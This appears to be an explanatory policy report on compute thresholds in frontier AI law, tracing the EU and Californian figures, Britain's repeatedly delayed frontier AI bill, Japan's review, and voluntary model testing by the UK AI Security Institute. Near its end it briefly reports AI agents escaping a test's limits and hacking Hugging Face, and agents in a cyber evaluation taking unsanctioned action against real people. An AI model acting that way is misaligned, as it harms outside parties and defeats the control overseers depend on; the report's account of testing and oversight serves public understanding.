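# Why the United Kingdom and Japan set no statutory compute threshold for frontier AI

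## What a compute threshold is and which laws use one

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. If a developer uses more than that to train an AI model, the developer takes on legal duties or the law presumes the model to be risky. The European Union and California both have thresholds aimed at frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The United Kingdom and Japan have none, though the UK opened a public institute to test frontier models in 2023 and Japan passed a statute on AI in 2025.

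### Counting the operations

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve that output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. "Floating-point" refers to the way computers store those numbers. The EU's definition, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes an "integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base". In base ten, for example, 0.0375 becomes 375 × 10^-4.

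Engineers also rate chips in operations per second, and they use nearly the same abbreviation, FLOPS. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly defines the legal unit as a rate per second, although the thresholds are totals.

Chip speed matters for estimating total compute. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two methods. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and their running time. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days and 10^26 in just under four months if they ran constantly. Real chips are idle some of the time, so a careful estimate of the total is lower.

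The parameter-based method estimates compute from the model's size and the amount of training text. For a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × (3 × 10^11) × 10^13 operations, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This calculation is less reliable for more complex architectures, which the *Collection* lists among the unsolved difficulties, along with checking training runs that a company has not declared.

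Both methods rely on quantities that a developer largely fixes before the run begins, which is much of the attraction for lawmakers. *Recital 112* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of the EU's AI Act, gives the reason. Training takes so much planning, including reserving computing resources, that a provider can know before training ends whether its model will cross the threshold.

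Compute is also attractive because it gives a rough idea of what a model will be able to do. In *Recital 111*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the legislators described training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", given the state of the art when the law came into force. They expected better algorithms and hardware to make the figure out of date. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says lawmakers use the measure mainly because it identifies potentially dangerous systems early and easily, "albeit imperfectly".

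### What a trigger does

A statute that regulates only some companies needs a trigger, a condition that determines which companies it covers. A compute threshold is one kind of trigger.

A good trigger lets a company find out early whether a project will fall under the law. California's legislators were unusually explicit about this in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, which is reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act requires the state's Department of Technology to review the main definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition will apply to them, how complicated it is to find out, and whether anyone else can check the answer. A count of operations does fairly well on all three criteria, while a judgement about how dangerous a model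 will be does badly on the first and probably on the others too.

A compute threshold gives regulators a list of developers to supervise. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Officials can then talk to the developer before the model reaches the market. Recital 112 stresses the value of this notice for models that will be released as open source, because compliance may be harder to secure once anyone can download them. A government without such a rule has to learn about new models from public announcements or from developers who choose to share their plans.

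### The European and Californian figures

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, a model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) in total, or ten trillion trillion. The provider may try to show that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

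The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the quality or size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access.

California's act defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the European figure. It describes a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be used for many tasks. The act gives developers no procedure for rebutting the classification and officials no power to designate a smaller model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run for which it intends to use that much compute.

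A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". It must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, in addition to the release and incident reports required of every frontier developer. The legislature wrote in its findings that it did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. It acknowledged that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state might then need another law.

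The two laws also count different things. The European total includes pre-training (the long first phase on a large body of data), the generation of synthetic training data, and fine-tuning. California's includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but the law doesn't mention synthetic data. Because later work counts, a model can pass California's threshold after its first release. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning some months later, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the modified model.

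President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level no publicly known model had reached at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS traces the high compute thresholds in later state bills back to it. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws similar in structure to California's.

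Neither figure changed in 2026, though the law around both of them did. The EU amended its act on 8 July with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a package meant to simplify the rules. The consolidated text of 27 July still has 10^25 in Article 51, and the Service Desk, which marks amended passages, marks no amendment there. The Commission can change the number by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the AI Act authorises, without a new act of Parliament. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, and observers expected tens of models to exceed it within months, but the Commission had made no commitment by April.

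In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). They set criteria for independent verification bodies and create a registry of auditors, but do not require developers to undergo audits. In mid-November, Moses concluded in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) that SB 53 was still the only state law with real force over frontier developers. A day later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced proposals for state-set safety standards, compulsory independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. These recommendations are not binding until the state turns them into law.

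California's definition may still change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, lists the question of which companies the policy should cover among the design choices the state still faces. The first annual review of the definitions is due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

### Compute, capability, revenue and use

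Legislators can use triggers other than compute, and most laws combine several. A capability threshold is based on what tests show a model can do, rather than on the compute that went into it. Capability is closer to the danger that worries lawmakers, but test results arrive only after training, and according to Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, a model's full abilities may become clear only once people are using it. Some developers still prefer capability thresholds. On the day Newsom signed the auditor laws, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

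A revenue trigger covers companies that can afford to comply. Accountants can determine which companies are covered, but a company's turnover doesn't measure the risk of a particular model. A use-based trigger depends on where people use the system. South Korea's framework act, for instance, attaches duties to "high-impact" systems in sectors such as healthcare and energy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*.

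The best-known objection to compute thresholds was also about use. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, saying that it would impose stringent standards based on a model's size without enough regard to whether the model was deployed in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold but attaches much lighter duties to it. This suggests that he objected at least partly to the duties in SB 1047.

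### Britain and Japan in early December 2026

The United Kingdom and Japan had relied mainly on soft law, meaning guidance and voluntary commitments that no court will enforce. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies signed in May 2024, are soft law. The AI Act and SB 53 are hard law, meaning binding rules with legal consequences.

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The act does not classify AI by model or risk and contains no penalties, and its only direct obligation on businesses is to endeavour to cooperate with government measures. Although it is hard law in form, it requires so little of companies that it has little need for a threshold to determine when obligations apply.

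By December, Japan was preparing an amendment to its AI legislation. A Cabinet Office working group of seven outside experts from universities, law firms and business began reviewing the legislation on 28 October 2026. On 11 November, officials showed the group a draft that would place binding duties on businesses handling AI above a certain level of performance, according to a report by 日本時事新聞, *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

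Papers for the group's first meeting compared the European threshold of 10^25 with the American states' 10^26. A member replied that compute requirements would fall over time, so the law would also need categories based on measured capability. Another recorded opinion was that companies will hold back if they cannot tell whether a rule applies to them. These concerns conflict, because compute is the measure that goes out of date fastest but also the one a company can check most easily in advance. At the time of the report, the group had not decided which criteria to use.

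Britain had no frontier AI statute. The government promised legislation in 2024, and early in 2025 *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* named the expected bill as a place where a compute threshold might appear next. By December 2026 the government had not published a bill. In the meantime, the UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside government with no regulatory powers, tested models by agreement with their developers.

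In the UK, the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads at the opening of a parliamentary session, lists the main bills the government intends to introduce. A House of Commons select committee, a cross-party group of MPs, questions ministers and outside witnesses on a subject and publishes recommendations. The government normally replies to a committee's report but does not have to accept its recommendations, and ministers control most of the time the Commons has for debating bills.

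## The British frontier AI bill promised in 2024 and deferred since

Britain has no compute threshold because it has no frontier AI law to put one in. No minister appears to have rejected compute as a trigger, and the government proposed using it in February 2024, in the paper that dealt most directly with the question. A new government promised a bill that summer, then postponed it and widened its scope. By autumn 2026 the minister responsible doubted that Britain needed a bill.

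### The 2023 white paper and the case for existing regulators

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its AI policy in a white paper. According to the AI Standards Hub's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, it contained five principles for regulators to interpret and apply within their own fields, and it proposed a central government team to assess risks and coordinate the regulators. The principles covered matters such as safety, transparency, fairness and accountability. Under this plan a medicines regulator would deal with AI in medicine and a financial regulator with AI in lending, but no one would regulate the models themselves.

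The argument for the plan was that an AI system's risk depends on where and how people use it. The government repeated this argument in February 2024 in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to the consultation on the white paper, but made an exception for the most capable general-purpose models. A flaw in one such model can do harm in healthcare and recruitment at the same time, and the model's developer does not fall neatly within any single regulator's remit.

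The response included an invented case to show the difficulty. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it on a foreign company's model trained on biased hiring data. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, who claims discrimination. Equality law tends to put the liability on the accountancy firm, which had no part in building the model and can't repair it.

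Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found much the same problem two and a half years later. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and noted that no single body coordinated the regulators. The committee also thought large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses using their systems.

Ministers nevertheless continued to rely on existing law. In May 2026 an MP asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach to frontier models. The minister replied that several of the incidents involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law robustly (*Artificial Intelligence*, Hansard, the official record of debates in Parliament). That is a fair answer about harmful output, but it doesn't address models that nobody tested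 before release, because none of those laws requires a test.

### How the 2024 response would have identified the models

Once the government had accepted that the most capable models might need their own rules, it had to explain how a law would identify them. Britain's definition of frontier AI for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was relative, like the EU's "high impact capabilities". The standard set by such a definition rises whenever somebody releases a better model, and a company can't tell from it whether a model still in training will qualify.

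For legislation, the response proposed "dynamic thresholds" that officials could adjust quickly as AI advanced. The first thresholds could rest on forecasts of a model's capabilities, with training compute and capability benchmarking as proxies. Benchmarking meant testing in particular risk areas to find where high capability brings high risk.

The government thought compute and capability tests together could predict capabilities reasonably well "at least for the time being", and that the law might need a range of thresholds. It gave no figure for compute, named no benchmark, and didn't explain how to combine the two.

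The law's coverage would depend on whether a model had to cross both the compute and capability thresholds or only one of them. If it had to cross both, a developer could train a fairly small model that scored very well on a test of hacking skill, and the law would not cover it. The developer of a larger model would have to wait for test results to find out whether it was covered, losing the early notice that compute gives. If crossing either threshold were enough, the law would cover the small model and keep the early notice, but it would also cover very large models that turned out to be mediocre. The government listed the design of a "compound threshold" among its questions for further work, along with whether compute was a useful proxy for the time being.

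The response also set out when the government would legislate. Ministers would have to conclude that existing mitigations were no longer adequate and that existing legal powers couldn't deal with the risks. They would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments effectively, and to have a targeted measure that reduced the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. The government argued that acting too soon could produce rules that missed the real risks or quickly went out of date.

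This test is demanding, and parts of it are hard for outsiders to apply because only the companies and the UK institute see most of the evidence on whether voluntary commitments work. The government's position would weaken if more firms began building highly capable systems, which it wrote would make voluntary arrangements much harder to govern.

It planned a series of discussion papers and an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024. Before the update was due, Sunak called a general election, which Labour won.

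### "The most powerful artificial intelligence models"

Labour used firmer language before it took office. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, said a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their testing data. The party's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Both commitments appear in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird.

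The King's Speech of 17 July 2024 was more cautious. It said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The speech included more than 35 bills, but Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reported that ministers had not proposed a specific law on AI. The law firm Clifford Chance noted in *Labour's approach to UK digital regulation* (2024) that the briefing notes, which normally describe each bill, proposed no immediate AI legislation either. Lawyers at Bird & Bird found nothing in the speech or the notes about what the requirements would be.

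The government also never defined "the most powerful". The manifesto's wording suggests a list of companies and the speech's wording suggests a class of models, which would lead to different laws. A list of companies is easy to write while everyone can name them, and it needs no threshold. But it goes out of date as soon as a new company catches up, and it covers a listed company's minor models unless the law excludes them. A class of models needs a boundary, whether in compute, test results or a regulator's judgement. The February 2024 response had begun to address that problem, but Labour's public statements did not take it further.

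### The short bill of late 2024

The government held to its promise for several months. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Kyle said in November 2024 he would legislate within the next year. On 21 November the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords that the government was committed to "new, binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most advanced AI models". He said the law would build on the voluntary commitments from the Bletchley and Seoul summits and strengthen the role of the UK institute (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). In January 2025 the government formally agreed with the Commons science and technology committee that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, and said it would shortly consult on its proposals (SCL, *UK government publishes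 response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025).

Accounts of the bill's planned contents differ. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported that it would require AI companies to submit large language models to the institute for testing, and that people had expected the bill before Christmas 2024. Jackson described a bill that would make companies' existing promises on pre-release testing legally binding. But a day after Vallance's speech in the Lords, Hersey (2024) reported in *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says* that a minister had told senior lawmakers testing might remain voluntary even after an act of Parliament gave the institute a statutory footing.

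The two versions would have needed different triggers. An act that only established the institute in law would place no duty on companies, so it could do without a threshold. An act that enforced existing promises could apply just to the companies that had made them, though it would miss any developer that had signed nothing. A general duty to submit models for testing would need a boundary, since thousands of language models exist and the institute could not test them all. It is unclear whether anyone in government had drawn that boundary. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that one Labour source had told the Guardian there were "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". Another source believed that a bill had been ready before Christmas.

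### The delay, growth and the Trump administration

In February 2025, City AM reported, citing three Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer. President Trump had just returned to office and was undoing President Biden's AI safety measures. At a summit in Paris that month, Vice-President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation" in Europe, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign a declaration that dozens of other countries supported.

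The press, citing unnamed sources, gave two reasons for the delay: ministers wanted to stay close to Washington, and they feared that a bill would deter investment, particularly by American technology firms. In its public statement, the department mentioned only the second reason, and only indirectly, saying that it was refining proposals that would "incentivise innovation and investment" and would consult in due course. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, had asked Vallance whether the missing bill was a response to criticism of Europe by Vance and Musk. The American explanation is well reported and fits the timing, but ministers did not offer it as their reason.

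American opposition also became a less persuasive reason for delay over time. On 4 June 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Alexander of Cleveden told the Lords that the Trump administration had issued an executive order that week "compelling new AI frontier models to be submitted for review" (Hansard, 2026). If her description is right, the administration had adopted something close to the duty that Britain had shelved partly to please it. California had passed a law with a threshold the previous September, and it applies to several of the companies Britain had worried about offending. Six weeks after Alexander's speech, ministers still had no frontier bill to announce, which suggests that American opposition was no longer the main obstacle, if it ever had been.

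The growth argument combines two separate claims. One is that a strict law would slow the spread of AI through the economy. Jackson cites a Microsoft report which estimated that a five-year delay in rolling out AI could cost Britain more than £150 billion. Microsoft has a commercial interest because it sells AI, and its figure concerns how fast ordinary businesses adopt the technology. A testing duty on a handful of developers would affect adoption only if it made them hold back their products in Britain.

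The other claim is that developers would move research and data centres elsewhere, but that depends on which companies the law covers. A duty on companies that train models in Britain would give them a reason to train abroad, while a duty on companies that sell powerful models in Britain would apply equally to labs in London and San Francisco. Computing also noted that Britain already had some of the highest electricity prices in the world, which would matter more to data centre operators than a testing requirement.

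The delay was bad for business too. Steven Farmer, a partner at the law firm Pillsbury, told City AM that companies want certainty and that Britain risked creating uncertainty that could itself hold back investment. Viscount Camrose, who had been AI minister under Sunak, made a similar complaint when peers debated the plans on 29 April 2025. In the same debate, Vallance said the consultation would start "later this year", according to the law firm RPC.

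### Lord Holmes's alternative

While the government delayed its own bill, a Conservative peer, Lord Holmes of Richmond, had a complete one before Parliament. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, first introduced in November 2023, was a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an MP or peer who is not a minister. Few such bills become law without government help. Holmes wrote in *Proposed AI Bill scuppered by general election* that his bill had cleared all its stages in the Lords when the 2024 election ended its progress. He reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025).

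The bill would have set up an AI Authority to look across the existing regulators and find the gaps between them. This directly addressed the weakness that the joint committee later described in the white paper. The bill also provided for the labelling of AI products, independent third-party audits and public engagement, according to *Private Members' Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords* (Brown, 2023).

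Holmes's bill contained no compute threshold and had little need for one, because its duties would have applied to businesses that develop, deploy or use AI. It therefore depended on a definition of AI in general, and would have covered a firm using a bought-in tool to sort job applications as well as the maker of a frontier model. The bill was much broader than Labour's promise, and the government did not support it. The law firm Clyde & Co, in *The relaunched UK AI Regulation Bill* (2025), judged that the bill fitted poorly with the government's pro-business outlook, citing the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, which focused on promoting AI companies and attracting talent.

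### Copyright enters the bill

In June 2025 ministers changed the plan again, to one comprehensive bill covering both AI and its use of copyrighted material. They deferred it until at least the next King's Speech, which Chambers' *UK AI Bill loading… considerations for in-house counsel* placed at around May 2026.

Copyright was by then the most heated AI dispute in British politics. The government had consulted on letting AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Newspapers and the creative industries campaigned against the idea, and peers fought over it during the passage of a data bill that year. Putting frontier safety into the same legislation tied a measure that would affect a few developers to a dispute involving publishers, musicians and photographers, so ministers had to settle the copyright question before they could introduce either part.

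The effect was visible by November, when the Labour minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the Lords it would be "premature to decide the nature or timing" of legislation until the government had finished talks it had promised during the passage of the data act (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). Ministers had still been repeating their commitment to legislate that summer. *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill*, published by PoliticsHome when Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary, notes that Vallance's wording in the summer of 2025 was almost identical to Kyle's in July 2024.

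In March 2026 the government dropped the copyright opt-out as its preferred option. The chair of the Commons culture committee complained in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter to the minister for creative industries, that seven months later the government had still not said what it would do instead.

### The King's Speech of May 2026

The King's Speech did not mention the wider AI bill. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the omission conspicuous because Labour had so often committed itself to AI legislation. The article described a programme that spread digital matters across many other bills.

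In July 2026, a minister answering a question on AI legislation told the Lords that the government was bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill", so that regulation would drive the growth needed to seize AI's opportunities. On safety, the minister pointed to the UK institute's work on understanding what models can do (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In 2025, growth had been a reported reason for delaying a frontier bill, and it was now the purpose of the bill the minister cited.

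Pressure rose again over the summer, after Andy Burnham became prime minister. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter on 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether the government still thought companies' voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements.

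Four days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham in support. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

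Ministers left open the possibility of some legislation. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference soon afterwards, he said more bluntly that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

### Copyright as a substitute for a safety law

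Narayan argued at the conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it. Narayan added that copyright law made it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported these remarks alongside the views of lawyers, who disagreed.

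John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. Training on anything else can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil lawsuit by the owner, and a risk of being sued is different from a prohibition. In Buyers's view, Narayan had described the cost and difficulty of licensing very large datasets.

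Even if the minister were right about the law, copyright would do little for safety. Whether training is lawful would depend on who owns the data, so a dangerous model trained on licensed text would be allowed. Copyright is also of little use against training abroad. Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI over the training of an image generator, but had to drop that claim after accepting that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK.

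The argument also fits badly with the government's other policies. Until March 2026 ministers had preferred to relax the copyright rules on which Narayan was now relying. A shortage of computing capacity is a weak safeguard because the government is working to end it. Ministers had designated data centres as critical national infrastructure and created "AI Growth Zones" to get them built faster.

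### Institutions before statutes

Narayan made a better case on 12 October at Imperial College London, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Narayan recalled that Parliament passed laws during the Industrial Revolution to protect children in mills and factories, but that they "achieved little because the state lacked the capability to enforce them". In 1833 Britain created a factory inspectorate, which began with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that to protect people, the state must build institutions with the expertise to act as well as pass new laws. The modern counterpart was the UK institute, with more than a hundred technical experts.

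A threshold is of little use to a government that can't check a company's figures or judge what a model can do, and Britain built up that expertise early. But the analogy with the factory inspectors is incomplete. The Factory Act of 1833 created the inspectors, limited children's working hours and gave the inspectors power to enter the mills. Earlier laws had failed for lack of inspectors, and the inspectors would have achieved little without the right to enter. The UK institute is like inspectors without that right, since it has the experts but sees a model only when the developer agrees. The history favours building the institution and giving it powers together, which is roughly what Labour had promised in 2024.

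Narayan also treated the two as compatible, saying in the speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. Narayan did not explain what would make a frontier law necessary, whereas the 2024 response had listed conditions.

### How far a British law could reach

The remaining argument concerns jurisdiction. Narayan told the audience at Imperial that many of the challenges lie beyond Britain's borders and that the open distribution of capable models makes it "impossible to be an isolated island". The government therefore planned to make AI a central focus of its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham made the same argument in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), a statement of 30 November that called on nations to act together.

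American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and a British inspector has no right to enter an office in California. The usual reply is that Britain already regulates foreign companies through its market. The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to online services with a significant number of British users, wherever the provider is based. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to a tenth of its worldwide revenue and ask a court to restrict access to its service. A frontier AI law could work the same way, as the EU's already does by imposing duties on anyone who places a covered model on the European market.

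Narayan's own record supports the reply. In the same speech, the minister took pride in banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, announcing a social media ban for under-16s, and standing up to "the richest man in the world" and seeing Britain's position upheld. Most of the large companies affected by such measures are foreign.

Access to a market gives a government only limited leverage, however. In early 2025 British officials ordered Apple to make encrypted iCloud data available to them. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British users instead of weakening it worldwide. British customers ended up with less security, and the officials did not get the access they wanted. An AI developer facing a testing duty could likewise keep its best model out of Britain, though it would have less reason to do so if the duty resembled ones it already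 met in Europe. On this reasoning, a British threshold copied from the EU or California would be easier to enforce than an original one.

Open models are harder to regulate because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can run a copy, and a court order against the developer won't remove the copies already downloaded. A market-based law could still stop British companies from offering the model as a service, but it couldn't stop people from running it on their own machines.

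A duty that begins when a product goes on sale in Britain would also come too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, did so during a test. A law could make safe conduct during development a condition of selling the finished model, but officials would then rely on evidence from laboratories abroad. These limits show that a British law would be incomplete, but not that it would be pointless. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that most leading developers were outside British jurisdiction, but still listed the lack of statutory powers over access to models as a gap to close.

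## Voluntary model testing by the UK AI Security Institute

Britain relies on the judgement of staff at the UK AI Security Institute, rather than a statutory trigger, to decide which models to test. The staff examine the models and brief ministers, but their findings create no legal duties.

### The Bletchley promises

The institute came out of the summit that Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the end of the summit, a group of governments and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to work together on testing new models before release. The agreement was a political statement, with no signed contract and no date for handing over a model.

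Ministers wanted the institute to improve the government's understanding of AI. In the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government argued that it needed this understanding to write effective rules. In a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) called the institute the first of its kind in the world.

Companies gave the AI Security Institute access to their models slowly and unevenly. In February 2024 the institute announced on its blog that it had begun testing models before their release. Two months later Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading company to have allowed anything close to pre-release testing. By October the institute had published results for four language models from major companies and had run several pre-release tests. At the end of the year it published joint evaluations with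 its American counterpart of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which were already on sale.

Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to Chi Onwurah ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that "security" better reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its research remained broader, and later studies covered how chatbots inform voters and how models persuade people.

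No statute defines the institute, so a minister could change its name and emphasis in a speech. The Burnham government disbanded the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in July 2026, as Saran reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (2026).

### The Seoul commitments

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, made more detailed promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework setting out which severe risks it would consider intolerable, how it would tell whether a model was approaching that threshold, and what it would then do. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below its own threshold.

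The signatories thus accepted thresholds, but each company wrote its own. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

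A capability threshold like this one leaves a lot to judgement, such as how many systems count as "many" and when a target is "hardened". Under the Seoul commitments, these judgements are made by the developer, which has a financial interest in the answers and can change the definitions later.

The commitments didn't require companies to give British testers access to their models either. Each company agreed only to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in assessing its models. A company could refuse the institute access, report that it had done so, and still meet the commitments.

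### How a test works

Institute staff use their judgement to choose which models to test. Under the founding paper, they were to concentrate on the most advanced capabilities and consider both open-source systems and those behind access controls. They had evaluated more than 30 models by December 2025, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The institute can test open models without permission, because anyone can download the weights. In mid-2026 it found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

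A closed model runs only on its developer's computers, so testers need an agreement with the developer. The institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI for several years. It signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it began a collaboration with Microsoft that covers evaluating high-risk capabilities. Such a memorandum normally records intentions and is not enforceable in court.

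The developer then supplies the model, ideally before release. In November 2025, for example, the institute published alignment tests on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, a version saved late in development that may differ from the released model. Alignment tests look for behaviour that departs from what a model's developers or users intend. Because the developer sets the launch date, it also decides how many days the testers get.

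The access and information a developer provides limit what testers can learn. A model with its safeguards on refuses many dangerous requests, so a test of the public product measures the safeguards and the underlying ability together. With the safeguards off, testers can see what the model would do for someone who had found a way round them. For work on safeguards, the AI Security Institute credited Anthropic and OpenAI with providing "in-depth model access", including tools and details that neither company makes public. Testing also carries risks. In July 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute then stopped the work, investigated and tightened its controls.

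Some tests are long lists of questions. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. On a cyber range, which is a simulated network, it must carry out every step of an attack in order. Other teams test models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, try to defeat their safeguards, or check whether they would sabotage safety research.

The institute gives its results to the developer and to officials, and until the end of 2025 it shared its findings mainly through these private channels. The arrangement works best when testers find a weakness in the safeguards, which the developer can fix before launch. If they find that a model is very good at something dangerous, there may be no quick fix. The developer alone decides whether to add safeguards, restrict the release, postpone it or go ahead.

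### Staff and budget

The AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By October 2026, it had more than a hundred technical experts.

The institute's funding is easy to overstate because ministers quote several totals. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office cited another £500 million on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £500 million covers frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It was already in the Budget, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* dated to 28 October.

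The package gave the institute an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that sum is part of the £500 million, it is 24% of it. The package also gave £60 million to a National Cyber Shield and £70 million to a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

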